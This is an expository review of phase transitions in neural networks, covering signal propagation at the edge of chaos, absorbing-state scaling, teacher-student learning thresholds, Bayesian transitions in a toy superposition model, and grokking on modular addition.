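For tanh with σb = 0.3, the formula gives a correlation depth of about 16 layers at σw = 1.3. The depth rises to about 165 layers when σw is 0.01 below the boundary, and to about ten times that when σw is 0.001 below it.

The same number χ governs training. Gradient descent computes how a change in an early weight would affect the loss by passing a signal backwards from the last layer to the first. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that each layer multiplies the mean square of this signal by χ. Over 240 layers, a χ of 0.9 shrinks it by a factor of about 10¹¹, so the early layers barely learn (the vanishing gradient problem), while a χ of 1.1 enlarges it by nearly 10¹⁰ (the exploding gradient problem). When Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units,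 the rates of growth and decay agreed well with the theory. The deviations occurred near the critical point, and they attributed these mainly to the networks' finite width.

They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers to classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using two training algorithms. The networks were trainable up to a depth of about 6ξ, where only about e^(−6), or 0.25%, of the original difference from c* remains. This limit did not visibly depend on the dataset, the algorithm or the length of training. The theory predicts the shape of the trainable region but, as Schoenholz and colleagues acknowledge, does not explain why the multiple is 6. By this rule, the tanh network with σw = 1.3 should train up to about 100 layers, even though it is well inside the ordered phase. A network therefore needs to start near the boundary only if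 it is very deep. *Opening the Black Box* (2024) also treats sufficient correlation depth as a precondition for training.

Schoenholz and colleagues showed that even a tiny amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the critical point and makes ξ finite everywhere. Two copies of the same input pass through different sets of active units and drift apart, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. A weak field similarly removes the critical point of the Curie-Weiss magnet. In the dropout experiments, switching off 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ still predicted which networks would train.

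### Merged signals as an absorbing state

A diverging correlation depth suggests a continuous transition, but identifying which kind requires exponents and scaling. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) provide both in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*. They start from the fact that if two signals become identical at some layer, they stay identical at every later one. This makes identical signals what physicists call an absorbing state, one that a system can enter but never leave. In the branching process for neuronal avalanches, the absorbing state is silence.

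Their order parameter is ρ = 1 − c, which is zero in the ordered phase and positive in the chaotic one. For infinitely wide, fully connected networks with a smooth activation function, it follows a simple equation near the boundary:

dρ/dl = γ(σw − σc)ρ − κρ²

Here σc is the critical value of σw, and γ and κ are constants that depend on the activation function and the biases. The first term makes small differences grow above the boundary and shrink below it, and the second term limits the growth. Setting the right side to zero gives a final value of ρ = (γ/κ)(σw − σc) above the boundary. This value is proportional to the distance from the boundary, so its exponent, β, is 1. The correlation depth is inversely proportional to the same distance, so its exponent, ν, is also 1.

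For tanh with σb = 0.3, γ is about 0.60 and κ about 0.233. At 0.01 above the boundary, ρ settles near 0.026, a correlation of 0.974. At the boundary, the first term disappears and ρ falls as 1/(κl), a power law with no characteristic depth, so two inputs have a correlation of about 0.96 after 100 layers and 0.996 after 1,000.

These exponents and those of the branching process belong to the mean-field class of absorbing transitions. Tamai and colleagues rescaled the curves of ρ for several smooth activation functions by the predicted powers, and the curves collapsed onto one another except in the first few layers. The curves are solutions of the recursions for q and c, so their collapse mostly confirms the mathematics. The theory also gives the exponents directly, without the fitting that makes many claims of criticality doubtful.

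This universality does not cover every activation function. In a ReLU network at the boundary between order and chaos, ρ falls as 1/l² instead of 1/l because the activation function has a sharp corner. *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015) had already reported that in recurrent networks the shape of the activation function determines the behaviour near the transition, and that a sufficiently sharp function makes large networks chaotic at every connection strength.

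*Scaling and Resizing Symmetry in Feedforward Networks* (2023) fits power laws to the decay of correlations at criticality and obtains exponents that rise from 0.21 to 0.74 as σb goes from 2 to 6. These fits are weak evidence against the exponent of 1 in the 1/l law, because they include an adjustable constant and start from inputs very close to the fixed point. Tamai and colleagues show that, for such inputs, ρ stays almost constant for many layers before the 1/l decay begins, so a power law fitted across both stretches would give an exponent that is too small.

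The evidence for convolutional networks is numerical. These networks, common in image processing, connect each unit only to a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, so the difference between two signals spreads from place to place. The transition is still mean-field if the network has infinitely many channels (parallel sets of units that cover the whole image). If the number of channels is finite, the difference fluctuates randomly as it spreads, and Tamai and colleagues argue that this puts the transition in a different class, directed percolation.

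Tamai and colleagues tested this with one-dimensional networks of 10 channels, averaged over a million runs, and two-dimensional networks of 5 channels, averaged over 4,000. The curves collapsed reasonably well when rescaled with the known exponents of directed percolation, where β is about 0.28 in one dimension and 0.58 in two, although the one-dimensional curves tilted away from each other. They took the exponents from earlier work instead of estimating them from their data, and chose the critical σw that gave the best collapse. This leaves less room for adjusting parameters to improve the collapse than fitting everything at once, but it doesn't show that other exponents would have done worse. Directed percolation is a plausible class for convolutional networks, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the mean-field result in fully connected ones.

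### Width, and networks too narrow for chaos

The theory has to be corrected for the finite width of real networks. Tamai and colleagues simulated tanh networks of 50 to 400 units per layer at the critical point of the infinite network, with 10,000 runs at each width. When they multiplied ρ by the width n and divided the depth by n, the curves for all widths coincided. This is finite-size scaling with width as the size variable, and it is valid because the weight variance follows a fixed 1/n rule.

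The result fits an equation with one extra term:

dρ/dl = −(μ/n)ρ − κρ²

The constant μ is about 0.66 in this case. The new term makes the signals merge faster, just as reducing σw by about 0.02 would for 50 units, or by about 0.003 for 400. So a finite network placed exactly at the calculated boundary has a finite correlation depth, just as a finite magnet has a rounded transition. Tamai and colleagues conclude that n should be at least μL for a network of L layers to behave like an infinitely wide one, which is only 66 units for 100 layers.

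They also measured stability at different widths by following a tiny difference through 100,000 layers and computing its average growth rate. A negative rate means the difference dies out. At width 50, the plot of this rate against σw is already close to the infinite-width plot. A network small enough to run on a laptop is therefore a good stand-in for measuring stability in one with thousands of units per layer.

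The agreement does not hold in still narrower tanh networks, where the growth rate is negative at every σw that Tamai and colleagues tried, so there is no chaotic phase. An earlier version of their paper, *Absorbing Phase Transitions* (2023), concludes that the transition needs enough neurons acting together and is therefore a phase transition rather than just a change in the behaviour of a single equation.

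Saturation is a likely reason. Large weights push most tanh units toward the flat ends of the curve, where small differences nearly disappear. A wide layer almost always has some units near the middle, which can pass the difference on and enlarge it. A layer with only a few units often has none, and one such layer can undo the growth produced by many others. Tamai and colleagues note that the details depend on the activation function. Someone who experimented only with very narrow tanh networks would not see the chaotic phase or any sign of it.

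Finite width also affects the shape of the boundary. D'Inverno and colleagues varied σw and σb in small steps and recorded whether two inputs were still distinguishable after 1,000 layers. At a width of 1,000, the boundary was close to the theoretical curve for both fully connected and convolutional networks. In narrower networks it was a fractal, with finer detail appearing each time they zoomed in. Averaging over thousands of random networks, as Tamai and colleagues did, would probably smooth out this detail. The theory therefore describes typical networks well, but near the boundary it may not predict which side a particular narrow network is on.

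### Why starting at the boundary is not enough

Schoenholz and colleagues said they were studying whether a network can be trained, not how well it performs afterwards. Starting near the boundary allowed their networks to fit the training data but did not ensure that they generalized. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 98% on new MNIST digits, but only 55% on new CIFAR-10 images.

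*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) analyses how very deep, extremely wide networks fail away from the boundary between order and chaos. In the ordered phase, they become harder to train as depth increases but can still generalize. In the chaotic phase, they can fit the training data if the learning rate (the size of each training step) falls exponentially with depth, but they generalize badly. Chaotic networks behave like hash functions, which assign unrelated codes to similar inputs, so what they learn about one picture doesn't carry over to a slightly different one.

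Tamai and colleagues show that a network exactly at the boundary can fail in either of these ways. Their argument uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In an infinitely wide network with a small learning rate, the kernel stays fixed during training, so its initial value determines what the network learns.

At the boundary, the kernel depends on the product κL, where L is the number of layers and κ sets how fast correlations rise toward 1. The network generalizes well only if κL is neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, a training step on any example changes the outputs for all examples by nearly the same amount, so the network learns the differences between them very slowly. If it is too large, the kernel for two different inputs is one third of its value for identical inputs, however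 similar the two are. Training on a picture of a cat then affects the output for another cat no more than the output for a truck, and predictions for new inputs become almost independent of the input.

The suitable range depends on how similar the training inputs are to one another, and Tamai and colleagues call their estimate of it rather loose. They derived the estimate from the kernel theory and didn't train networks to check it. Still, κ varies along the boundary while the exponents stay the same, so two critical networks with the same exponents can differ greatly in how well they learn at a given depth.

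Grzejdziak, Loog and Tax reach a similar conclusion from the signals themselves. In *Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Networks*, they argue that keeping q constant is necessary but not sufficient for training very deep networks. The usual calculation averages over all possible random weights, but a particular network has one set of weights and a limited dataset. As depth increases, the variance across that dataset moves further from the calculated value. This can happen in the ReLU example above, where σw² = 2 keeps the strength of each signal constant, but two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.996 after 100 layers and are hard to tell apart.

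In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) pointed out that the condition χ = 1 keeps only the average size of small changes constant, so some changes may still grow enormously while others vanish. They therefore studied a stronger property, dynamical isometry, in which the network preserves the size of nearly every small change. In their experiments, deep networks with this property learned orders of magnitude faster than networks without it.

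### What practitioners did instead

The simplest part of the theory, choosing the initial weight variance to suit the activation function, has become standard practice. The best-known case is σw² = 2 for ReLU. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) extends the rule to ReLU networks with random noise, replacing 2 with 2/μ₂, where μ₂ is the mean square of the random factor that multiplies each unit's output. According to *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019), researchers have also applied the analysis to convolutional, recurrent and residual networks.

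For very deep networks, though, designers mostly changed the architecture so that the exact starting variance mattered less. Normalization rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, which stops q from vanishing or exploding but doesn't by itself make χ equal to 1. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, so the block only has to compute a change to the signal. If each of L blocks adds an independent change with 1/L of the signal's variance, the total variance grows by a factor of less than 2.72 however many blocks there are. Gradients can also travel back through the additions without passing through the blocks. Schoenholz and colleagues describe both techniques as indirect ways of getting signals through a deep network, and *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2018) offers a theory of starting weights that includes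 them.

Most current language models use both techniques, so results about the edge of chaos in plain networks don't transfer to them directly. Tamai and colleagues suggest that a residual connection acts like the external drive in theories of self-organized criticality, because adding a block's input back to its output separates signals that merged within the block. They have not tested this comparison. The edge of chaos concerns only the starting weights. It is different from the edge of stability, which is a limit on how sharply the loss surface can curve during training before gradient descent becomes unstable.

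## Learning transitions in networks small enough to solve

Theorists have also worked out exactly how some very simple networks learn. The control parameter in these calculations is usually the amount of data per neuron or per weight, and the solution gives both the location and the order of a transition.

The oldest example is the Hopfield network, a model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982. It has N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, and a connection between every pair. Storing a pattern strengthens the connection between two neurons if they have the same value in the pattern and weakens it if they differ. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and repeatedly sets each neuron to the sign of its total input. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) shows a network of 400 neurons restoring a noisy letter A while also storing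 31 other patterns.

The order parameter is the overlap m between the final state and the stored pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall and near 0 for an unrelated state. It obeys the Curie-Weiss equation with an extra noise term from the other patterns:

m = E[tanh((m + √(αr) z)/T)]

Here α is the number of patterns per neuron, r measures the interference between patterns, z is a standard normal variable, and T is the noise in the neurons' updates. Without this noise, the solution with a large m disappears when α passes about 0.138, which Kinzel rounds to 0.14. For 400 neurons, that is about 55 patterns. Just below the limit, m is still about 0.97, so fewer than 2% of the neurons are wrong. Just above it, the final state has nothing in common with the stored pattern. This sudden drop in m is a first-order transition, so the capacity of a Hopfield network is not a critical point. The limit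 depends on the storage rule, since other choices of connections can store up to two random patterns per neuron.

### Counting the students that survive

A Hopfield network only memorizes. The simplest network that generalizes is the perceptron, which multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. Suppose every weight must be +1 or −1. One such perceptron, the teacher, labels αN random inputs, and a second, the student, has to find the teacher's weights from these examples. The problem is to determine how many examples the student needs.

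Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, answer this by counting. The overlap R between student and teacher is the average product of their corresponding weights. A student with overlap R differs from the teacher in a fraction (1 − R)/2 of its weights, and the number of such students is about e^(N H), where

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), with p = (1 − R)/2

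Each perceptron divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to its weights. Two perceptrons disagree only on inputs that lie between their boundaries, so if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the student's error on a new input is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by π:

ε = arccos(R)/π

The student agrees with the teacher on all αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). Multiplying this by the number of students gives the average number of survivors at overlap R, which is about

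e^(N [H + α ln(1 − ε)])

If the expression in square brackets is negative, this number goes to zero as N grows. That happens once α exceeds H/(−ln(1 − ε)), so this ratio is the number of examples per weight that eliminates all students with overlap R.

| Overlap R | Weights that differ | Error ε | Examples per weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 25% | 1.45 |
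| 0.9 | 5% | 14% | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.68 |

The ratio peaks at 1.448, near R = 0.7. With more than 1.448 examples per weight, only the teacher fits all the examples, so any student that fits them generalizes perfectly. Haussler and colleagues credit this limit to earlier work by Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida.

The last rows of the table show why the error doesn't shrink gradually to zero. Students that almost match the teacher are the easiest to eliminate, because there are few of them and each still makes a fair number of mistakes. With N = 1,000, a student with one wrong weight has an error of 2%. Its chance of surviving 1,000 examples is about one in 700 million, and there are only 1,000 such students. At 1.4 examples per weight, the only wrong students likely to survive have overlaps between about 0.53 and 0.82, or errors between 19% and 32%, so there are unlikely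 to be any with errors between zero and 19%.

### The true threshold and the jump

The count gives an upper limit, because the average number of surviving wrong students can be much larger than the typical number. If one set of examples in a million leaves a billion wrong students and the others leave none, the average is 1,000 but the typical number is zero. For 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples, the formula gives an average of roughly 10²⁰.

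Physicists calculate the typical number of survivors with the replica method, which averages the logarithm of that number so that rare sets of examples no longer dominate. They obtain this average by studying several copies of the student at once. Haussler and colleagues quote a replica threshold of 1.245 and say that it agrees with exhaustive computer searches of networks with up to 32 weights. The replica result had no rigorous proof for many years, until Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) supplied one in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* and put the threshold at about 1.249. The threshold must be at least 1, because each label gives at most one bit of information and the student needs one bit for every weight.

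At the threshold the error of the best possible student falls discontinuously to zero. The mechanism is easiest to see when training is very noisy, a case that Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, analysed by treating the student's weights as a physical system with a temperature. The student then settles at the overlap that minimizes

a ε(R) − H((1 − R)/2)

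where a is the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature. The first term favours students with low error and the second favours overlaps that many students share. One minimum is always at R = 1, the teacher. Kinzel reports that a second minimum, with a lower overlap, is the deeper of the two until a reaches 1.69 and doesn't disappear until a reaches 2.08. Between those values a student can remain in the poor state even though the perfect one is more stable, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Two separate states exchange stability, which makes the transition first-order. Kinzel adds that it remains qualitatively the same without noise.

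The jump depends on the weights being discrete. If they can take any value, there are always students slightly closer to the teacher, and the error falls smoothly. Repeating the count roughly, with volumes in place of numbers of students, gives an error of about 1/α when there are many examples per weight, so halving the error takes twice as much data. Barbier and colleagues found that the error also falls smoothly when some of the teacher's weights are zero and the rest follow a bell curve. *Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space* describes the same contrast in networks of finite size, where a student with discrete weights eventually reaches zero error but one with continuous weights never does.

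### Having enough data and finding the answer

Above 1.249 examples per weight, the data determine the teacher's weights, but a student still has to find them. Even 100 weights have about 10³⁰ possible settings, too many to try one by one. Barbier and colleagues therefore compared the best possible student with approximate message passing, an algorithm that estimates every weight and repeatedly corrects the estimates against the examples. For very large networks, a short recursion predicts the overlap between the algorithm's estimates and the teacher's weights at each step.

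In principle, 1.249 examples per weight are enough to find the teacher, but approximate message passing succeeds only above 1.493. Between these thresholds, there are two stable states, and the algorithm settles in the poorer one, with a mediocre overlap, because it starts with no information about the teacher. That state disappears at the upper threshold. Barbier and colleagues call the interval the hard phase. They know of no efficient algorithm that does better there and tend to think that none exists, but nobody has proved it. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) reports that both thresholds roughly double with three classes instead of two, because the student then has twice as many binary weights to find.

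The gap can be wider for ordinary training methods. In another of Barbier and colleagues' examples, the teacher outputs +1 if its weighted total is far from zero and −1 if it is close to zero. The best possible student goes from random guessing to perfect generalization at exactly one example per weight. Message passing does no better than guessing until about 1.36 examples per weight, and it generalizes perfectly only above about 1.566. A standard neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with a considerably larger training set and many more steps.

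When a network suddenly starts to generalize as its training set grows, the jump may therefore mark either the point where the data become sufficient or the point where the algorithm stops failing. The learning curve alone doesn't show which. The two points differ by 20% to 57% in these solved models, and usually neither is known for a large practical network.

Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, nevertheless apply this picture to modern deep networks. They propose that mislabelling some of the training data works like reducing the number of examples per weight, and that stopping training early works like raising the temperature. Sudden changes in generalization would then be phase transitions. The model helps organize observations, but it is only qualitative, and Martin and Mahoney warn against broad claims about realistic networks, which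 have many more interacting settings.

### Learning transitions without a jump

First-order transitions aren't critical in the strict sense, so the binary perceptron has no critical learning transition. Continuous learning transitions can occur in other networks, for example when the student network has a symmetry that learning breaks.

In one small model, a teacher and a student network each have two hidden units with binary weights and combine the two units' outputs into one answer. Swapping the hidden units doesn't change the output. With few examples, each of the student's units resembles both of the teacher's equally. With more, each begins to match a different one of the teacher's, just as a cooling magnet has to settle on up or down. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) reports that under approximate message passing, this specialization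 begins continuously at about 1.58 examples per input, and the error then jumps to zero at about 1.99. The continuous transition is a property of the algorithm, since a student with unlimited computing time would skip it and jump straight to perfect generalization at about 1.54.

The order of a transition can also depend on a small part of the design. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) solves a model of a single attention head, one of the parallel attention operations in a transformer layer, as it learns to copy. The control parameter is again the amount of training data. In the standard design, a function called softmax converts the head's raw scores into proportions, and the ability to copy appears through a first-order transition. With linear attention, which omits softmax, the ability appears through a second-order (continuous) transition followed by a gradual crossover. An abrupt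 gain in a softmax transformer may therefore be due as much to the softmax as to the task.

The specialization of hidden units and the onset of copying in linear attention are critical in the strict sense, at least for the infinitely large systems that the theories describe. Like the Curie-Weiss magnet, these networks have no defined distance between units, so the sign of criticality is a growing susceptibility.

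Learning can also proceed through several stages. In *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, Thériault (2025) studied restricted Boltzmann machines. These networks have one layer of units for the data and one for hidden features, and they learn a probability distribution instead of a rule for labelling. When the teacher's features were correlated, the student passed through several regimes as its dataset grew, capturing the features in increasing detail. So even networks simple enough to solve do not always have a single learning threshold per task.

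### Six features in two dimensions

The toy model of superposition connects this theory to networks that researchers train by gradient descent. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has units. In the version that Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analysed, six input features pass through a layer of only two units, and the network has to reconstruct all six. Its output is

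ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

where W is a 2 × 6 matrix of weights and b holds six biases, 18 parameters in total. Only one feature is active in each example, with a strength chosen evenly between 0 and 1.

Each feature corresponds to one column of W, which is an arrow in the plane. If two arrows point in similar directions, activating one feature also produces some output for the other, and negative biases suppress most of this interference. Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons are stationary points of the loss. In the hexagon, the six arrows are 60° apart. An active feature produces output for its neighbours only when its strength exceeds about 0.71, but the biases also reduce the output to zero for any feature weaker than about 0.35. The pentagon represents five features more accurately but does not represent the sixth, which contributes 1/18 (about 0.0556) to the pentagon's loss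 of 0.06874. The hexagon's loss is lower, at 0.04819.

With enough data, learning should favor the hexagon because its loss is lower. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, predicts how much data is enough. It applies to models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter values can give the same function. The theory takes a Bayesian approach, assigning a probability to every possible set of weights rather than considering a single trained network. This probability, called the posterior, depends on how well the weights fit n examples and on a prior preference that doesn't depend on the data.

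The total probability of a region of weights depends on its loss and on its volume. Around any solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within a small tolerance t of the best shrinks as t^λ. The power λ is the local learning coefficient, and a higher value means that fewer nearby weights do almost as well. With n examples the posterior tolerates an excess loss of about 1/n, so the effective volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm of the region's probability gives its free energy, up to smaller terms:

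F ≈ n L + λ ln n

The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. The loss term grows faster with the amount of data than the λ term, so solutions with a low λ tend to be most probable when data are scarce, and solutions with a low loss are most probable when data are plentiful.

For these polygons, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, which leaves 17 directions for the hexagon and a λ of 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow can change in two ways and its bias in one without affecting the loss, so 14 directions remain and λ is 7. The two free energies are equal when

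0.02055 n = 1.5 ln n

which gives n ≈ 445.

### Checking the prediction

Chen and colleagues also drew samples from the posterior at different values of n, using ten datasets for each, and classified every sample by the shape of its arrows. The switch from pentagon to hexagon occurred between 600 and 700 examples. They had predicted 601, which is higher than 445 because it includes the effect of the prior. The prior favours small parameters, and the hexagon needs longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon, so the prior adds about 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's.

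The apparently excellent agreement is based on loss values that are missing a factor of one half. Chen and colleagues define the probability of an output as proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), so L should be half the average squared error. Including the missing factor changes the prediction substantially.

| | Without prior term | With prior term |
|---|---|---|
| Loss as Chen and colleagues give it | 445 | 601 |
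| Loss with the factor of one half | about 1,010 | about 1,317 |

If the sampling program also left out the half, then 601 is the right number to compare and the theory's prediction was good. Otherwise, the other constant terms that the formula ignores must make up the difference by changing the 2.75 to about −3, which is possible because nobody has calculated them precisely. Either way, the samples confirm that the posterior moves from the simpler solution to the more accurate one, but they are a weaker test of the exact sample size at which this happens.

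The switch is also gradual. If these two polygons were the only options, the hexagon's probability, calculated from the published values, would rise from 10% at about 480 examples to 90% at about 725. Chen and colleagues call this a Bayesian phase transition, and two separate solutions exchange dominance, as at a first-order transition. But the network has only 18 parameters, and a system of fixed size has no true singularity. The switch would be sharp relative to the number of examples only if the solutions' local learning coefficients differed by much more than 1.5, which could happen in larger networks. There is no critical point in the strict sense, because neither solution changes continuously into the other.

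### A jump in training is a different event

The control parameter of a Bayesian transition is the number of examples. During a training run, that number stays fixed while time changes, and the loss can drop suddenly without one competing state replacing another.

A network with one weight in each of two layers, and no nonlinearity, is enough to show it. Suppose that the product u of the two weights should equal a target s. If the weights start out equal, gradient descent with very small steps gives

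du/dt = 2u(s − u)

If the product u starts at 0.001, it reaches half its target s at time 3.5 when s is 1 and at time 23 when s is 0.1. When a network learns both targets in parallel, its loss drops twice with a plateau in between, although the equation is smooth and has no threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the general result that deep linear networks learn different components of the data at different rates. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics because the network lingers near one stationary point after another.

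Training time can have a true threshold when the network is infinitely large. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) solves the training of a linear student network that learns a single pattern from a teacher. The singular values of the student's random starting weights, which measure how strongly the weight matrix stretches inputs in different directions, fill a continuous band. Training narrows this band and strengthens the teacher's pattern until, at a definite time, one singular value separates from the rest. This happens after a single update or later, depending on the starting conditions. The two-weight example has no such threshold, though a plot of the loss could show a sudden improvement in either case.

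### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues trained the toy model by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting many runs close to a square so that they would pass through several solutions. The loss levelled off at values that matched the known stationary points. Networks moved between variants of the square, from a square to a pentagon, and from the pentagon to a variant that always outputs the average value of the ignored feature. Transitions were uncommon, occurring in fewer than a third of the 30 seeds.

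No network moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Yet with 1,000 examples, the free energies calculated from the published values make the hexagon more than 1,000 times as probable as the pentagon under the posterior. The same values make the plain pentagon more probable than its variant until there are about 1,600 examples, but some networks trained on 1,000 moved from the plain pentagon to the variant. Chen and colleagues suggest that each training step may have only a low probability of reaching the hexagon, and they stress that a Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in training.

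Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, there is a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions at some sample size. That sample size can differ from the one used in training, so the pentagon's move to its variant is compatible with the hypothesis. The hypothesis would be false if a network moved to a solution with both a lower loss and a lower λ, and no penalty from the constant terms, because the new solution would then have more probability than the old one at every sample size and there would be no Bayesian transition between them.

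The toy model gives the hypothesis some support. Estimates of λ rose at every transition that Chen and colleagues observed in training. The free energies of the square and the pentagon cross at about 380 examples. The analysis was inconclusive for two of the moves between variants of the square, because any crossing would be at a very small sample size, where the formula is unreliable. The method for estimating λ also gave impossible negative values for some of the simplest solutions, though it still ranked them in the right order.

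A rising λ is only weak evidence for a Bayesian cause because, as Chen and colleagues note, theories of deep linear networks also predict that training moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, without using a posterior. A more specific test would be to use the free energies to predict, before training, which transitions it can make.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the hypothesis to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and again predicts that λ will rise at each transition. It also notes that changing the prior can delay or remove a Bayesian transition. This is a problem for the hypothesis because ordinary gradient descent has no explicit prior. Researchers could make an antecedent appear or disappear by choosing a different prior, unless they fix one in advance.

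## Grokking: delayed generalization tested as a phase transition

In grokking, a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks learning arithmetic. Other researchers have explained it as a first-order transition, as a continuous one, as self-organized criticality, and as slow training with no transition. Grokking is well suited to the finite-size tests because the networks take little compute to train and the task is easy to enlarge.

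### Adding on a clock

Most experiments use modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. With p = 7 and the hours numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 is 2 more than a full turn. The experimenter trains the network on a fraction f of the 49 possible sums and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4. The network can fit the training sums by memorizing their answers, but this doesn't help with the remaining sums, where a guess is right one time in seven.

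In one run from *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), a two-layer network trained on 158 of the 289 sums for p = 17 got all of its training sums right after about 400 steps. Its accuracy on the other sums didn't pass 50% until about step 7,000 or 90% until about step 10,500. The delay depends partly on the setup, because the run started from weights five times their usual size, which makes a network memorize first. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) lists changes to the architecture and the optimizer that shorten the delay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that weight decay was essential in the original experiments.

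### The circuit beneath the jump

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a small transformer computes once it has grokked modular addition. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and full turns drop out automatically. Each possible answer c gets the score

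cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. For 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock with k = 1, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the other four answers score below zero. With p = 97, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, since a wrong answer that nearly ties at one frequency usually loses at another. Researchers call this a Fourier circuit.

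Adding angles requires multiplying cosines. A unit that squares its input can do this directly, because the square of cos A + cos B contains 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Andrey Gromov used squaring units in 2023 to write down weights that solve the task, and *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) reports that trained networks converge to similar weights.

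Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circuit during training and found that it grew gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized. The network therefore changes more gradually inside than the jump suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests using the weights' alignment with a Fourier pattern, instead of accuracy, as an order parameter. But gradual growth in one finite network doesn't rule out a phase transition. Settling the question requires either a theory of very large networks or measurements at several network sizes.

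### A first-order transition at equilibrium

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) provide such a theory in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They remove training time from the problem by adding random noise to gradient descent and training until the statistics of the weights stop changing. The weights then follow a Bayesian posterior, and the control parameter is some combination of the amount of data, the noise level and the network's width.

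Their first example isn't arithmetic. A teacher with weights w\* receives an input x, computes z = w\*·x and outputs

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z)

with ε = −0.3. A student with N hidden units learns from n examples, each with d inputs. The linear part of y is easy to learn and the cubic part is hard. The order parameter is the overlap w·w\* between one hidden unit's weights and the teacher's. A unit with an overlap near 0 ignores the teacher's direction, and a unit with an overlap near 1 or −1 has specialized in it.

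When the network and its dataset grow together according to fixed rules, the probability of each overlap becomes proportional to exp(−d S), where S is a curve that acts like a free energy. Weight decay raises S away from zero overlap. The reduction in error that a specialized unit brings lowers it near 1 and −1. The balance between the two depends on a single combination of settings, which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction:

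u = n² σa² / (σ⁴ d N)

Here σ² is the strength of the noise and σa² sets the size of the output weights. Doubling the data or halving σ² makes u four times larger. When u is below about 30.2, S is lowest at zero overlap. At that value, separate minima near 1 and −1 become as deep as the one at zero, which makes the transition first-order.

To check this, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. The smallest networks had 700 hidden units and 150 inputs, and were trained on 3,000 examples with σa² = 8/700. For these values, the formula gives u = 30.2 at σ² = 0.18. The trained networks began to learn the cubic part at around that noise level, and the onset was sharper in larger networks. A network with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

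Just past the threshold, only some units specialize. Each one that does reduces the error, which weakens the pull on the others and keeps the minima equally deep over a range of u. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to water droplets coexisting with vapour in a container. As u rises further, more units specialize until none remain near zero. Although each unit's overlap jumps, the network's output changes continuously because it depends on the fraction of units that have jumped.

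They find the same sequence in a theory of modular addition with squaring units. For p = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, the mixed phase runs from σ² ≈ 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error falls by 30% over that range. These figures come from solving the theory's equations, with a weight-decay term added to make the equations easier to solve, not from measurements on trained networks.

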